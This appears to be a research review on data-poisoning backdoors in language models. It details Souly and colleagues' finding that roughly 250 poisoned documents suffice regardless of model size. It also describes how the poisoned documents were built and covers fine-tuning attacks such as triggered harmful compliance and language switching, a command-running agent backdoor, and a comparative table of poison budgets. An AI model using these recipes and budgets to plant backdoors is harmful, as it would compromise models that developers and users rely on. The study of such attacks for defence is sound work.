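The researchers pretrained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half as much text and on twice as much. For each of these eight combinations of model size and amount of text, they used 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents in separate runs. They repeated every run with three random seeds, for 72 models in all.

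Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. To test a model, the researchers added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured how much the perplexity of its output rose. A rise of 50 meant noticeably degraded text.

The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 the rise was above 200 at every model size by the end of training. Models of every size also developed the backdoor after training on about the same number of poisoned documents, a pattern that was clearest in the runs with 500.

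A poisoned document had 1,680 tokens on average, and the largest model trained on 260 billion tokens:

> 250 × 1,680 = 420,000 poisoned tokens
>
> 420,000 / 260 billion ≈ 0.00016%
>
> 0.1% of 260 billion = 260 million tokens ≈ 155,000 documents

An attacker who needed the 0.1% share that Zhang and colleagues used would therefore have to place about 600 times as many documents. Some attackers may still be able to do this. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that someone could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would be about 0.27% of the Dolma collection.

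### Language switching and fine-tuning

The researchers repeated the test with their English-to-German backdoor. To save computation, they continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, from halfway through its original run. They varied the share of poison from 0.1% to 5%, but the attack's success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had trained on.

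The researchers also started from three points in the model's original training, ranging from a quarter of the way through to almost the end. In each case, four entirely poisoned batches were enough. Each batch contained 1,024 passages, so this took about 4,100 poisoned passages, far more than 250. But poison was less effective when many examples were packed into one batch, so the larger number doesn't show that switching languages is harder to teach than gibberish. The researchers suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn the behaviour.

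Fine-tuning gave similar results. Souly and colleagues taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and the attack's success depended far more on the number of poisoned examples than on whether the clean data had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. When they taught GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch to German, the success rate passed 80% with between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. Ninety examples are 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.09% of the largest.

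For the GPT-3.5 Turbo experiments, they fitted a formula in which β is the number of poisoned examples and n the size of the dataset:

> attack success rate ≈ (2/n)^(0.9^β)

According to this formula, an attacker needs only about 17% more poison to reach an 80% success rate on a dataset of 100,000 examples than on one of 1,000. The researchers warn that many other formulas would fit about as well.

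The count also depends on how the model is trained. With 1,000 examples, the number of poisoned examples needed to pass 80% rose from 20 to 90 as the researchers lowered the learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the parameters. The attacker usually doesn't control this setting. The order of the data also mattered. When all the poison came at the start of fine-tuning, later training on 100,000 clean examples removed almost all of the backdoor.

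### Why this fits the theory

The number of poisoned examples a backdoor needs can stay constant as the dataset grows, because a rare trigger is absent from almost all clean text and doubling that text adds almost nothing that conflicts with the backdoor. This is compatible with Kearns and Li's bound, under which the amount of tolerable poison grows with N, because the bound concerns errors on ordinary inputs, and clean evidence about those grows with the dataset.

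The lethal dose conjecture could apply to an input with a trigger, but it describes the best defence, and Souly and colleagues trained their models in the ordinary way. Wang and colleagues cite a 2021 result by Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody suggesting that a defence is possible whenever the number of poisoned examples grows more slowly than the training set. A fixed count of 250 documents meets that condition, so it shows a weakness of current training methods, not a limit on what a defence could achieve. The defence that splits the data would be hard to use here, though, because a developer would have to train many separate language models, each on a small part of the text.

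### What the result does not cover

Souly and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only a narrow set of backdoors, and they do not claim that 250 documents would be enough for a complex goal such as making an agent take harmful actions in certain situations. They say future work should test whether more complex behaviours need more poison. Their largest model had 13 billion parameters, so it is also unconfirmed whether the count stays constant for the much larger models that leading companies train.

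They did not put the models through realistic post-training either. In a simplified version, they took models that had the language-switching backdoor and fine-tuned them to answer German questions in English. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 such examples greatly weakened the backdoor, and 100 or more brought its success rate below 30%. For Pythia, the rate fell almost to zero. This training directly opposed the behaviour, much as safety training opposes compliance with harmful requests.

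Attacks that make a model produce gibberish may be more durable. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, an attack using about a million poisoned tokens survived post-training. That is roughly two and a half times as many tokens as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents.

### Harder behaviours and larger models

The best 2026 evidence on harder behaviours comes from Hu and colleagues' agent backdoor. With a rare string as the trigger and 32 attempts per prompt, the backdoor succeeded on only 1.4% of prompts after the model trained on 2,500 poisoned documents, compared with 20% in a run with 200 times as much poison.

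Hu and colleagues' 2,500 documents were about 200 tokens each, or about 500,000 tokens in total. That is slightly more than the 420,000 tokens that reliably produced gibberish for Souly and colleagues. This suggests that the agent's behaviour needs more poison, but Hu and colleagues measured it after full post-training, while Souly and colleagues measured gibberish straight after pretraining. Nobody seems to have varied the difficulty of the behaviour while keeping everything else the same.

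Zhang and colleagues' comparison of four goals at one budget comes close, but their post-training data opposed compliance with harmful requests and not gibberish.

Model size may partly offset the growth in clean data. Bowen and colleagues fine-tuned models of different sizes on poisoned data and found that larger ones generally picked up harmful behaviour faster. After five passes through the data, this relationship was statistically significant for answering harmful questions and for slanting the sentiment of answers. In the Gemma-2 series, however, larger versions were probably less susceptible.

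If larger models learn more from each poisoned example, this could help explain why 250 documents were still enough when the clean data grew more than twentyfold. Souly and colleagues make this connection, but their main experiment increased model size and clean data together, so it could not separate the two effects.

### Budgets side by side

Rows with the same letter come from one set-up and can be compared, while rows with a dash can't be compared with any others. In set C, every goal has the same poison budget, but success is measured differently for each. Poison shares are calculated as a fraction of the whole training set, including the poison.

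| Set | Goal | Model | Share | Count | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Lu and colleagues | Lower accuracy in general | ResNet-18 | 2.9% | 3 images per 100 clean ones | 13.7 points lost |
| A | Lower accuracy in general | ResNet-18 | 50% | 1 image per clean one | 18.3 points lost |
| B: Carlini and Terzis | Misclassify one chosen picture | Image-text model | 0.0001% | 3 pairs | Worked |
| B | Misclassify pictures with a patch | Image-text model | 0.01% | 300 pairs | Worked |
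| C: Zhang and colleagues | Gibberish after a trigger | 604 million to 7 billion parameters | 0.1% | About 100 million tokens | Up to 100% of prompts |
| C | Prefer a product or false fact | Same | 0.1% | About 100 million tokens | Consistent shift |
| C | Comply with harmful requests | Same | 0.1% | About 100 million tokens | No consistent effect |
| D: Souly and colleagues, pretraining | Gibberish after a trigger | 600 million parameters | 0.0035% | 250 documents | Worked |
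| D | Gibberish after a trigger | 13 billion parameters | 0.00016% | 250 documents | Worked |
| D | Gibberish after a trigger | 13 billion parameters | 0.00006% | 100 documents | Failed |
| E: Souly and colleagues, fine-tuning | Switch to German | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 5% to 9% | 50 to 90 of 1,000 examples | Passed 80% success |
| E | Switch to German | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.05% to 0.09% | 50 to 90 of 100,000 examples | Passed 80% success |
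| F: Hu and colleagues | Run a command after a rare string | 4 billion parameters | 0.1% | About 500,000 documents | 20% of prompts in 32 attempts |
| F | Run a command after a rare string | 4 billion parameters | 0.0005% | 2,500 documents | 1.4% of prompts in 32 attempts |
| –: Jagielski and colleagues | Errors on one group of images | VGG-16 | 0.5% | 126 images | 74 points lost in the group |
| –: Gao, Pang and colleagues | Output that never ends | GPT-4o | 10% | 1 of 10 examples | Answers of maximum length |
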